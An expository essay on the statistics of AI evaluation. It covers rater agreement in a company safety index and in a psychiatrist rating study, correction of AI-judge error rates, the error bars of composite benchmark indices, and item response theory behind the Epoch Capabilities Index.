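The scores in the Future of Life Institute's index suggest roughly how many people graded each domain. Each letter grade is worth a number with one decimal place, so the average of three grades must be a third of such a number. All eight scores in Current Harms fit this pattern; for example, 2.43 is 7.3/3 and 1.77 is 5.3/3, rounded to two decimal places. Three people therefore probably graded this domain, which was the minimum the institute allowed. The eight scores in Governance and Accountability similarly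 fit five graders. Describing the index as the verdict of eight experts therefore overstates how many opinions went into each grade.

When three reviewers grade a domain, one who raises a company's grade by a full letter raises its domain score by 0.33 and its overall score by about 0.06. One such change would have lifted Z.ai above xAI, or Meta above Z.ai. xAI would have needed at least seventeen to catch Google DeepMind. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is therefore much more reliable than the order within the rest.

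An average score shows how much the reviewers disagreed only if it is near the bottom of the scale. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.00 in Existential Safety, so every reviewer must have given them an F. Z.ai and Meta scored 0.33. The lowest passing grade, a D-, is worth 0.7, so each company must have received at least one F and at least one passing grade. Higher up, very different sets of grades can give the same average. Google DeepMind's 2.10 in Current Harms could have come from nearly unanimous grades of C, C and C+, or from an A, a C+ and an F.

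Other ratings of companies are of limited use for checking the index's scores. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published safety frameworks, supplied the indicators for the index's Safety Frameworks domain and, in July, evidence as well. The institute's own reviewers do all the grading, but if the two ratings agreed, some of the agreement would come from the shared indicators and evidence.

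### The intraclass correlation

If the institute released the individual grades, an analyst would probably start with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a standard measure of agreement between raters who give numbers. Suppose that every rater grades every company, and write the grade that rater $j$ gives company $i$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how far company $i$ truly lies above or below it, and $r_j$ is how generous or strict rater $j$ is. The last term, $e_{ij}$, covers everything else, including a rater's particular liking for one company. The ICC for a single rater is the share of the variance that comes from the companies:

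$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E}$$

Suppose the companies' true scores have a variance of 0.36, the raters' severity has a variance of 0.24, and the remainder has a variance of 0.60. The ICC is $0.36/1.20 = 0.30$, so 70% of the variance in single grades does not reflect real differences between companies. Averaging over eight raters divides the severity and remainder variances by eight, which raises the reliability to $0.36/0.465 = 0.77$, matching the Spearman–Brown formula. With three raters, the reliability is 0.56.

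These figures treat a strict rater as a source of error, which is right if the reader wants to know whether a company deserves a C. In a comparison of two companies that the same raters graded, severity cancels:

$$\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_2 = (s_1 - s_2) + (\bar e_1 - \bar e_2)$$

The analyst can therefore drop $\sigma^2_R$ from the formula when ranking companies. This raises the reliability in the example from 0.30 to 0.38 for one rater and from 0.77 to 0.83 for eight raters. A published ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they calculated.

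If some graders skip some companies, differences in how strict the graders are don't cancel out when companies are compared. In the index's Information Sharing domain, seven of the December scores are consistent with an average of five grades, but Meta's 0.85 is not. One grader may have skipped Meta, in which case its score depends on whether that grader was strict or lenient.

Severity can also distort comparisons between editions, because the panel changes. If a new member is a full grade stricter than the person they replace, every company's average in a five-grader domain drops by 0.2. A uniformly stricter panel can't be the main reason scores fell in July, though, because it would have lowered the top three companies' scores as well. A panel that was harsher only towards companies that disclose little would fit the pattern better. According to the Future of Life Institute, the July reviewers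 disagreed on how to grade the governance of companies with little evidence to assess.

The eight overall scores in December had a standard deviation of 0.68, but no reliability figure is available for them. If their reliability were 0.77, the standard error of measurement would be $0.68 \times \sqrt{0.23}$, or roughly 0.33 points. If it were 0.95, the standard error would be about 0.15 points, which is still three times the gap between xAI and Z.ai.

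The December scores are some evidence against the larger error estimate of about 0.33 points. The five lowest scores lie within 0.19 points of each other. If each score contained an independent error of about 0.33 points, five scores would fall that close together less than 1% of the time, even if the companies were equally good. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison singles out five companies for having close scores. The reviewers may also have treated all companies that disclose little the same way, in which case the errors would not be independent.

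### Three psychiatrists rate the same answers

Some studies publish individual ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate four language models' answers to the same 90 invented messages from people with mental health problems, 360 answers in all. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which answer, and they rated each one from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales together and discussing practice examples.

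The three psychiatrists agreed poorly. The single-rater intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for whether an answer made the limits of AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised these figures to 0.223 and 0.556. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 10 psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for the limits of AI.

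The three raters disagreed most about answers where mistakes could do the most harm. Their ratings of answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts were on average about 0.60 points from the three-rater mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.26, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

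Much of the disagreement came from differences in how strictly the psychiatrists scored. On the limits of AI, the most lenient psychiatrist, A, gave an average score of 3.8, and the strictest, C, gave 2.1. C rated 332 of the 360 answers as a 2. Because all three rated every answer, this difference in strictness would cancel out in a comparison of the four models. The study's ICC counts it as error, so it understates how useful the ratings are for that comparison. But a rater who gives nearly every answer the same score contributes very little to the comparison.

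Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the limits of AI, alpha was −0.203. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative just because some raters score more harshly than others. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, the two ratings of each answer always differ, whereas two ratings picked at random from the whole pool differ only half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, although neither rater rated any answer above another. The ICC for this factor was low but positive, which suggests slight agreement about the order of the answers.

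### Incompatible standards or error?

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might drive them away. C emphasised cultural context. When scoring the limits of AI, C gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

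The paper concludes that A and C disagreed because they applied different standards, both defensible, rather than because of measurement error, which would imply a correct score that the raters missed. Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C produces a 3, a score that neither would have given. On this view, more calibration would not help, because for the two to agree, one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy.

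The interviews support this well for the limits of AI, where C could state the rule behind the low scores. A more specific rubric could still remove much of the disagreement. If the rubric stated that an answer needs an explicit reminder to score above 2, A could apply that rule without endorsing it. Choosing the rule would be a value judgment, but readers could see it in the rubric, whereas an average score hides it.

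The evidence for the other factors is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't separate stable differences in standards from ordinary inconsistency. The paper also presents C as finding the answers both inadequate and dangerous, because C gave the highest ratings for harm. This assumes that 5 means the most harm, but the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor in its rubric. If that description is right, C saw less harm than the others did.

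Even if experts hold incompatible standards, the average of their grades estimates the average verdict of similar experts, which a reader may reasonably want to know. But it doesn't show how divided the experts were. If eight experts' grades have a standard deviation of one grade point, their average has a standard error of 0.35. With 80 experts, the standard error would fall to 0.11, but the standard deviation would stay around 1, because adding experts does not make them agree. A panel's score should therefore come with both the standard error, which measures the precision of the average, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a single expert's view might lie from it. Jafari and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators report agreement between raters and disclose which expert perspectives went into the ratings.

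### Adjusting for strict raters

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and removes it from the scores. It belongs to item response theory (IRT), the family of models that relate the chance of success to a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty, and it adds the rater as a further facet. For letter grades, it can be written as

$$\log\frac{P_{cijk}}{P_{cij(k-1)}} = \theta_c - \delta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

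The left side is the log of the odds that rater $j$ gives company $c$ grade $k$ in domain $i$ rather than the grade just below. These odds rise with the company's quality, $\theta_c$, and fall with the difficulty of the domain, $\delta_i$, the severity of the rater, $\lambda_j$, and the height of the step up to that grade, $\tau_k$. All the terms are measured in logits. If an average rater is equally likely to give a company a C or a C-, a rater who is one logit stricter gives the C 27% of the time when choosing between the two.

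Adjusting for rater strictness with a Rasch model is most useful when raters grade different sets of companies. An ordinary average gives a lower score to a company that happens to get the strict raters. The Rasch model corrects for this by estimating each rater's strictness from the companies that several raters graded in common. Without this overlap, a strict rater can't be distinguished from a bad company. The model also assumes that a rater is equally strict with every company, so it would not correct for one who is harsh only towards companies that publish little.

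Severity can differ between demographic groups. Jafari and colleagues cite the DICES dataset, in which raters' demographics predicted their disagreements about safety. In one part of it, 104 people each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke unsafe replies from Google's LaMDA chatbot. Asian raters called a conversation unsafe in 39.1% of their ratings, compared with 28.7% for white raters. For conversations about gender and sexuality, white raters were an estimated 1.05 logits less severe than Asian raters in a many-facet Rasch model, with a standard error of 0.47.

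That standard error is large despite the many ratings because the comparison rests on only 21 Asian and 25 white raters. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 2.0 logits, or from almost nothing to a very large difference. Rating more conversations would not narrow the interval much, since the uncertainty comes mainly from which people happened to be in each group. The model also can't be used to determine which group is right, because it measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters and includes no outside standard of what is unsafe.

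### Why consistent AI judges can share a bias

Evaluators can easily check whether an AI judge is consistent, because they can run it on thousands of answers and repeat any judgment. But consistency is limited evidence that the judge's scores are right, since a judge that always prefers longer answers will prefer them again on the next run. Zhu showed that reliability coefficients depend heavily on the answers being marked, so they are no better as evidence.

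Using several judges does not solve the problem if they share a bias, which is plausible for language models trained on similar text. Write the score that judge $j$ gives answer $i$ as

$$X_{ij} = T_i + B_i + E_{ij}$$

Here $T_i$ is the answer's real quality, $B_i$ is a bonus or penalty that every judge gives it for an irrelevant feature such as length, and $E_{ij}$ is the judge's own error. If the three are independent, the correlation between two judges is

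$$\frac{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_B}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_E}$$

When judges share a bias, it counts as agreement and raises the measured reliability of their scores. Suppose the variance in each judge's scores is 6 from real quality, 3 from the shared bias and 1 from the judge's own errors. Two judges then correlate at 0.9, and the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.99. But that average correlates with real quality at only 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a single judge. Unlimited judges would raise this to only $\sqrt{6/9}$, or 0.82.

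An IRT analysis of the judges has the same limit. It can identify a judge that is stricter or more erratic than its peers, but if all of them reward length, the model treats long answers as better. Messing's variance components for AILuminate likewise leave out any mistake that the three judges made together. To detect shared bias, evaluators need information from outside the group of judges, usually human labels.

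### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

If the evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, correcting the total takes a few lines of algebra. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unsafe answers and $p$ the share that the judge flags. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and let $c$ be its specificity, the share of safe answers that it clears. The flagged answers consist of unsafe ones that the judge caught and safe ones that it flagged by mistake:

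$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also misclassify some cases. Suppose a judge flags 10% of a model's answers, catches 80% of unsafe ones and clears 95% of safe ones. The true rate of unsafe answers is then $(0.10 - 0.05)/0.75$, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are unsafe, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 safe answers, for a total of 100 flags. Almost half of the flags are false alarms because there are so many more safe answers than unsafe ones.

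The formula can also produce impossible results. If the same judge flagged 4% of another model's answers, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers should flag about 5% even if every answer is safe, so either chance lowered the count or the judge's false-alarm rate is different for this model. Reporting the rate as zero would hide the second possibility. The formula's denominator measures how much better the judge is than random flagging, and as it approaches zero, small errors in $p$ cause huge errors in $\pi$.

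### Estimating the error rates from human labels

In practice, nobody knows $s$ and $c$ exactly. The evaluator has people label a sample of answers, runs the judge on the same sample and counts the mistakes. If the sample contains $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe answers, and the judge separately grades $n$ further answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 c(1-c)}{m_0}}$$

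The first term under the root comes from the limited number of answers the judge graded. The other two come from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose an AI judge grades 2,000 answers, and people label a random sample of 600 others, of which 40 are unsafe. If the evaluator treats the judge's error rates as known, the standard error of the estimated unsafe rate is 0.9 percentage points. Including the uncertainty in those error rates raises it to 1.6 points, so the 95% interval around 6.7% runs from about 3.6% to 9.7%. Running the judge on a million more answers would reduce the standard error only to 1.3 points, because people would still have labeled only 600 answers.

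The 600 human labels alone would have given a standard error of 1.0 point. The correction did worse because it used the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, without using the direct evidence that 40 of the 600 answers were unsafe. When the labelled sample comes from the same model and prompts as the rest, a better method is to estimate the share of unsafe answers among those the judge flagged and among those it cleared, then apply those shares to the 2,000 answers. This gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the judge adds a little precision to the human labels.

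The correction with $s$ and $c$ is more useful when an evaluator has labelled one model's answers and wants to apply the results to another model. In the example, about 53% of flagged answers are unsafe. For a safer model with a true unsafe rate of 1%, only 14% would be, so reusing the 53% would overstate the risk. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the unsafe rate in this way, so they carry over if the new model's answers are as easy for the judge to classify.

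A judge's error rates may differ between models. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the answers from each of two models and clears 95% of each model's safe answers. One model's unsafe answers are subtler, so the judge catches only 60% of them, compared with 80% of the other's. After correcting for these errors, the rate of unsafe answers is 9.1% for the subtler model and 6.7% for the other. An evaluator who applied one model's error rates to both would report equal rates. Checking for this problem requires labelled answers from each model, including a fair number of unsafe ones.

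The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose the labellers recognise all 40 unsafe answers in the sample but mistakenly call 5% of the 560 safe ones unsafe. The sample then appears to contain 68 unsafe answers. Because the judge correctly rates most of the 28 mislabelled answers as safe, its sensitivity appears to be only 49%. The corrected rate comes out at 11.3%, the same as the labellers' own rate (68 out of 600), instead of 6.7%. The correction makes the judge's rate match the labellers' rate, so if labellers disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did, the corrected rate depends on which of them the evaluator hired.

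## How are many benchmarks combined into one score with an error bar?

The simplest composite is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights the publisher chooses. The main alternative is a latent-variable model, which treats each benchmark score as a noisy measurement of an unobserved capability and estimates that capability from whichever scores are available. Either kind can come with an error bar, but the error bar rarely accounts for everything that could have changed the score.

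### The error of a weighted average

Let $X_b$ be a model's score on benchmark $b$, with standard error $\mathrm{SE}_b$, and let the weights $w_b$ add up to 1. The composite is $\sum_b w_b X_b$, and its error is the same weighted sum of the separate errors. Its squared standard error is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \sum_b w_b^2\,\mathrm{SE}_b^2 + 2\sum_{b<c} w_b w_c\, r_{bc}\,\mathrm{SE}_b\,\mathrm{SE}_c$$

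Here $r_{bc}$ is the correlation between the errors on two benchmarks, not between the scores. Scores on a maths test and a coding test correlate because strong models do well on both, but the errors correlate only if something shifts both scores in the same direction, such as a lenient AI judge that grades both tests.

If ten equally weighted benchmarks each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors are independent, the composite has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.63 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the composite's standard error is $0.63 \times \sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.3}$, or 1.22 points. With a hundred benchmarks, the standard error would fall to 0.2 points if the errors were independent but only to 1.11 points if they were correlated, because averaging does not remove the error that the benchmarks share.

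The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of this kind. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations, and their published task counts put an upper limit on its sampling error. The average of $N$ independent task scores, each between 0 and 100%, has a standard error of at most $50/\sqrt{N}$ points. The table applies this limit to all the evaluations except AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, because its score is a rating from head-to-head comparisons.

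| Evaluation | Tasks | Weight | Largest standard error (points) | Contribution to squared error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 10% | 7.9 | 0.63 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 6.2 | 0.38 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 5.0 | 0.06 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
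| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 2.0 | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to about 2.35, so these eight evaluations give the index a standard error of at most 1.5 points if their errors are independent. Artificial Analysis runs five of the evaluations either three or five times each, which lowers the maximum to about 1.2 points if half the variance comes from run-to-run noise, as it does on Wang's curve.

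The first four tests in the table together have 308 tasks. They account for half the weight of the index and 95% of the error in the table. AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and AutomationBench-AA have a total of 4,657 tasks and account for about 2% of the error. Adding seventy science tasks would make the index noticeably more precise, while adding a thousand trivia questions would barely change its precision.

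### Weights, rescaling and versions

Sampling error describes how the index would vary if Artificial Analysis drew new tasks for the same nine evaluations and kept the same weights. It doesn't include the effect of changing the evaluations or weights, which the company often does. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the index with 63 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored 51 in version 4.3, released in September, after the company introduced harder tests to reduce saturation, the bunching of scores near the maximum.

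A new version of the composite changes the set of tasks being averaged, which changes a model's true score. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, even though they share a name and a scale. A fall of 12 points between versions is far larger than any sampling error, but it isn't evidence that the model got worse.

Weights can also decide which model is ahead within one version. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place in version 4.3 with 53 points each. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had a weight of 10%, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%. If the tie was exact and the other weights are rescaled proportionally, Astra would lead by 0.8 points with Terminal-Bench at 20%, and Fable would lead by 0.8 points without it. Nobody can say that 10% is right and 20% is wrong, so the order of these two models is best regarded as undetermined, even if every test had a million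 items.

Changing the category weights moves a model's total most when its category scores are uneven, and not at all when they are equal. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Each category has a weight of 25%. Raising knowledge work to 40% and lowering the others to 20% would lift the total to 29.0. Giving science the 40% instead would lower it to 23.4.

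Rescaling a benchmark's scores changes how much they affect the index, just as changing the benchmark's weight does. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number inferred from wins and losses against other models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 rating points is worth 5 points on the component and 0.75 on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points on the index, although the official weight would still be 15%. The company also freezes each model's rating on the day the model joins the index, so later comparisons do not change it.

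In an equal-weighted average of percentage scores, a benchmark influences the ranking in proportion to how widely it spreads the models. If scores on one test have a standard deviation of 3 points and scores on another have 18, the average mostly reproduces the order on the second test. Dividing each score by that test's standard deviation across models makes the influence equal, but it also magnifies noise where models are close together. A standard error of 2 points becomes 0.67 standard deviations on the narrow test and 0.11 on the wide one. The standard deviations also depend on which models the analyst included, so adding weak models can reorder the strong ones.

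### Missing results

Averaging whichever results are available favors models that were not tested on the hard benchmarks. For example, two models could each score 80% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one. If the evaluator runs one model on both and the other on only the easy benchmark, their averages are 55% and 80%.

Predicting the missing score is fairer but adds error. If scores on the missing benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and correlate at 0.8 with the available results, the prediction has a typical error of $15 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}$, or 9 points. At a weight of 10%, it contributes 0.9 points to the composite's error, compared with 0.2 for a measured score with a standard error of 2. An evaluator who treats the prediction as a measurement omits this extra error.

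### A safety score with a capability score inside it

Some composites take another composite as an ingredient. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Their dashboard combines a model's safety score $s$ with its capability $c$, which they take from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

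$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, and the user sets the weight $w$ with a slider. At $w = 0$ the score reflects only how safely the model behaved, and at $w = 1$ it reflects only how incapable the model is. Capability is included because misbehaviour in a more capable model could do more damage.

Any revision of the capability index that changes a model's capability score also changes its combined score. Claude Opus 5's capability score was 63 in version 4.1.1 of the index and 51 in version 4.3. If a model with those capability scores had a safety score of 70 and the user set $w$ to 0.5, its combined score would rise from $\sqrt{70 \times 37}$, or 50.9, to $\sqrt{70 \times 49}$, or 58.6. The model would look almost 8 points safer without any change in its behaviour. By comparison, standard errors of 3 points in $s$ and 1.5 in $c$ would give the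 combined score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Each item appears in four reworded forms and one simulated deployment, and the dashboard also lets users score it by the lowest of the five results instead of the average. Emmerson and colleagues found that using the lowest result reduced models' scores by 14 to 37 points, and they argue that an average can hide weak responses.

Part of that drop is probably noise, because the minimum of several noisy results is lower than their average even when all the conditions are equally hard. If a model independently gives a safe answer 90% of the time under each of five conditions, its average is 90% and its worst-case score is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With ten conditions, the worst-case score would be 35%. An evaluator worried about attackers who can make many attempts may want the worst-case score, but it means little without the number of attempts.

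### Inferring one capability from many scores

Factor analysis lets the data set the weights. The one-factor model assumes that a single capability, $\theta_m$, lies behind all of model $m$'s scores:

$$X_{mb} = \mu_b + \lambda_b\,\theta_m + \varepsilon_{mb}$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the average score on benchmark $b$, and $\lambda_b$, the loading, is the number of points that one extra unit of capability adds. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{mb}$, has variance $\psi_b$. If the analyst knows the loadings and variances and the remainders are independent, the best estimate of $\theta_m$ weights each benchmark by $\lambda_b/\psi_b$, and its standard error is

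$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_b \lambda_b^2/\psi_b}}$$

Suppose scores rise by 10 points per unit of capability on one benchmark and by 4 on another, and each has independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of a capability estimate is 0.5 units using the first benchmark alone and 1.25 using the second. Combining them with weights based on their precision reduces it to 0.46, so the weaker benchmark adds little. A plain average has a standard error of 0.51, slightly worse than using the better benchmark alone.

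The remainder includes a model's lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks as well as measurement error. If a developer trained a model heavily on code, the model's remainder on a coding benchmark will be positive on every run. The factor model treats this strength as noise, which is appropriate for a claim about general capability but makes the error bar too wide for a claim about these particular benchmarks.

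### Item response theory and test information

A straight line can't describe benchmark scores for long, since they stop at 0 and 100%. Item response theory replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. The discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply that chance rises around that point. Because each item has its own difficulty, models that answered different sets of items can be compared on one scale if enough other models answered both sets to link them.

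To get the precision of an estimate, consider $n$ items with identical curves. The share of correct answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}$. One unit of ability changes the expected share by the slope of the curve, $aP(1-P)$. Dividing the noise by the slope gives the standard error of ability:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}}{a\,P(1-P)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,a^2 P(1-P)}}$$

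The information from one item is $a^2P(1-P)$. When items have different curves, the analyst adds up the information from each, and the standard error is 1 over the square root of the total.

Saturation makes ability estimates less precise because the factor $P(1-P)$ shrinks toward zero as a model gets nearly every item right. On 100 items with a discrimination of 1, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 points on the percentage scale and 0.2 units on the ability scale. A model that gets 99% right has a standard error of 1 percentage point but 1.0 unit of ability. The second model's error bar on the leaderboard is five times narrower, even though its ability is measured five times less precisely. The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where models get nearly every item wrong.

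A benchmark's precision therefore depends on how difficult its items are. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. The mix of difficulties acts as another hidden weighting, since two models that differ only on hard questions will look tied on a benchmark of mostly easy ones. The researchers acknowledge that an even spread is a neutral default rather than the correct answer. A buyer with mostly easy work might prefer a benchmark with mostly easy items.

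Sun and colleagues also looked for gaps, stretches of difficulty without any items. They prove that if a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may miss the improvement entirely, however many times the evaluator reruns it. The proof allows improvement to take any shape, but in the IRT model, a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item, so scores on the items on either side of the gap would reflect some of the improvement. How much a gap matters thus depends on whether models improve in the smooth way that IRT assumes.

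### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three quantities determine the expected score $\mu_{m,b}$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$. They are the capability of the model, $C_m$, and the difficulty and slope of the benchmark, $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$:

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[\alpha_b\,(D_b - C_m)]}$$

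Two benchmarks on the list have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

Actual scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, and gives it a standard deviation of

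$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$$

This equals $\sigma_b$ when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_b$, which the fit estimates together with the other parameters.

Epoch AI estimates all of these quantities at once by Bayesian methods. It sets a prior distribution for each unknown, updates these priors with the scores, and draws many sets of values that are plausible given the data. The prior for capability is flat over a wide range, so it doesn't pull a model with few results towards the average. The fit ignores release date, developer and training compute. A model's published ECI is the mean of its draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the capability lies inside this interval.

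To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalization. This is because, on the curve, scores of 99.9% on everything would be compatible with any sufficiently high capability, and with a flat prior nothing else would limit the estimate.

Dividing the scatter by the slope of the curve, as before, shows how precisely one benchmark score locates a model when the benchmark's own parameters are known:

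$$\mathrm{SE}(C_m) \approx \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

The table assumes that $\sigma_b$ is 0.1 for both slopes.

| Score | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 ECI points | 5.0 ECI points |
| 80% | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 25.1 |

These are large errors for a single score. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Four independent scores of 50% on benchmarks with a slope of 0.21 would cut the error from 1.9 points to about 1.

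A steep benchmark is more precise near its own difficulty but saturates sooner. A model with an ECI of 167 is expected to score 99% on ARC-AGI and 85% on WeirdML. With the same assumed noise, ARC-AGI measures that model's ECI to within 9.6 points and WeirdML to within 7.0, so WeirdML, the shallower benchmark, is more precise at this level.

The assumed noise is also much larger than sampling error. At a score of 50%, $\sigma_b = 0.1$ equals the sampling error of a 25-question test, and most benchmarks have more questions than that. With 200 independent questions, sampling would explain only an eighth of the variance. The rest would come from differences in test set-up and from models that are better at one benchmark than their general capability implies. The ECI's intervals therefore partly account for this specialization, unlike the sampling error of a weighted average.

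### Two models without error bars

The ECI's scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI rescales every draw to fix two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This convention gives the anchors' scores no uncertainty, even though the models weren't measured perfectly. Their uncertainty is instead included in the intervals of all the other models.

How much moves depends on a model's distance from the anchors. Let $t$ be a model's position on the scale, with 0 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 at GPT-5. To a first approximation, its error after rescaling is

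$$e_m - (1-t)\,e_{\text{Sonnet}} - t\,e_{\text{GPT-5}}$$

where each $e$ is an error before rescaling. If the three errors are independent and typically 1 ECI point in size, a model at 150 ends up with an error of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4 points. A model at 170 has $t = 2$ and an error of $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4 points, even if its own test results are just as good. Two models near 170 share almost all of the anchors' error, so their separate intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about which of them is better.

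The interval also assumes a fixed set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that adding new models and benchmarks can change an old model's score even if its own data haven't changed. The fit accounts for uncertainty about the difficulty and slope of existing benchmarks, but not for the possibility that next year's benchmarks will test different skills.

### The error bars of the 2025 paper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used another method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. They fitted the same curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the parameters that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. For the error bars, they moved one model's capability away from its best estimate until the total loss, the quantity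 the fit minimizes, had risen by 5%.

That procedure shows how precisely the data determine each estimate relative to the others, but the resulting bar has no stated probability of containing the true value. Moving a model's capability by one standard error raises the sum of squared differences by about one unit of noise variance. The whole sum is roughly 1,070 such units (1,324 scores minus some 250 fitted parameters), and 5% of that is 54. If every score is equally noisy and the benchmark parameters are known, the bars therefore extend about $\sqrt{54}$, or seven, standard errors in each direction. They would also widen as results for unrelated models were added, because the total loss would grow. Under these simple assumptions, a reader who took the bars for 90% intervals would think the estimates far less certain than the data imply.

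### Is there only one capability?

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. The fit is still fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve explains 81% of the variance on average. The estimated capabilities also explain 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

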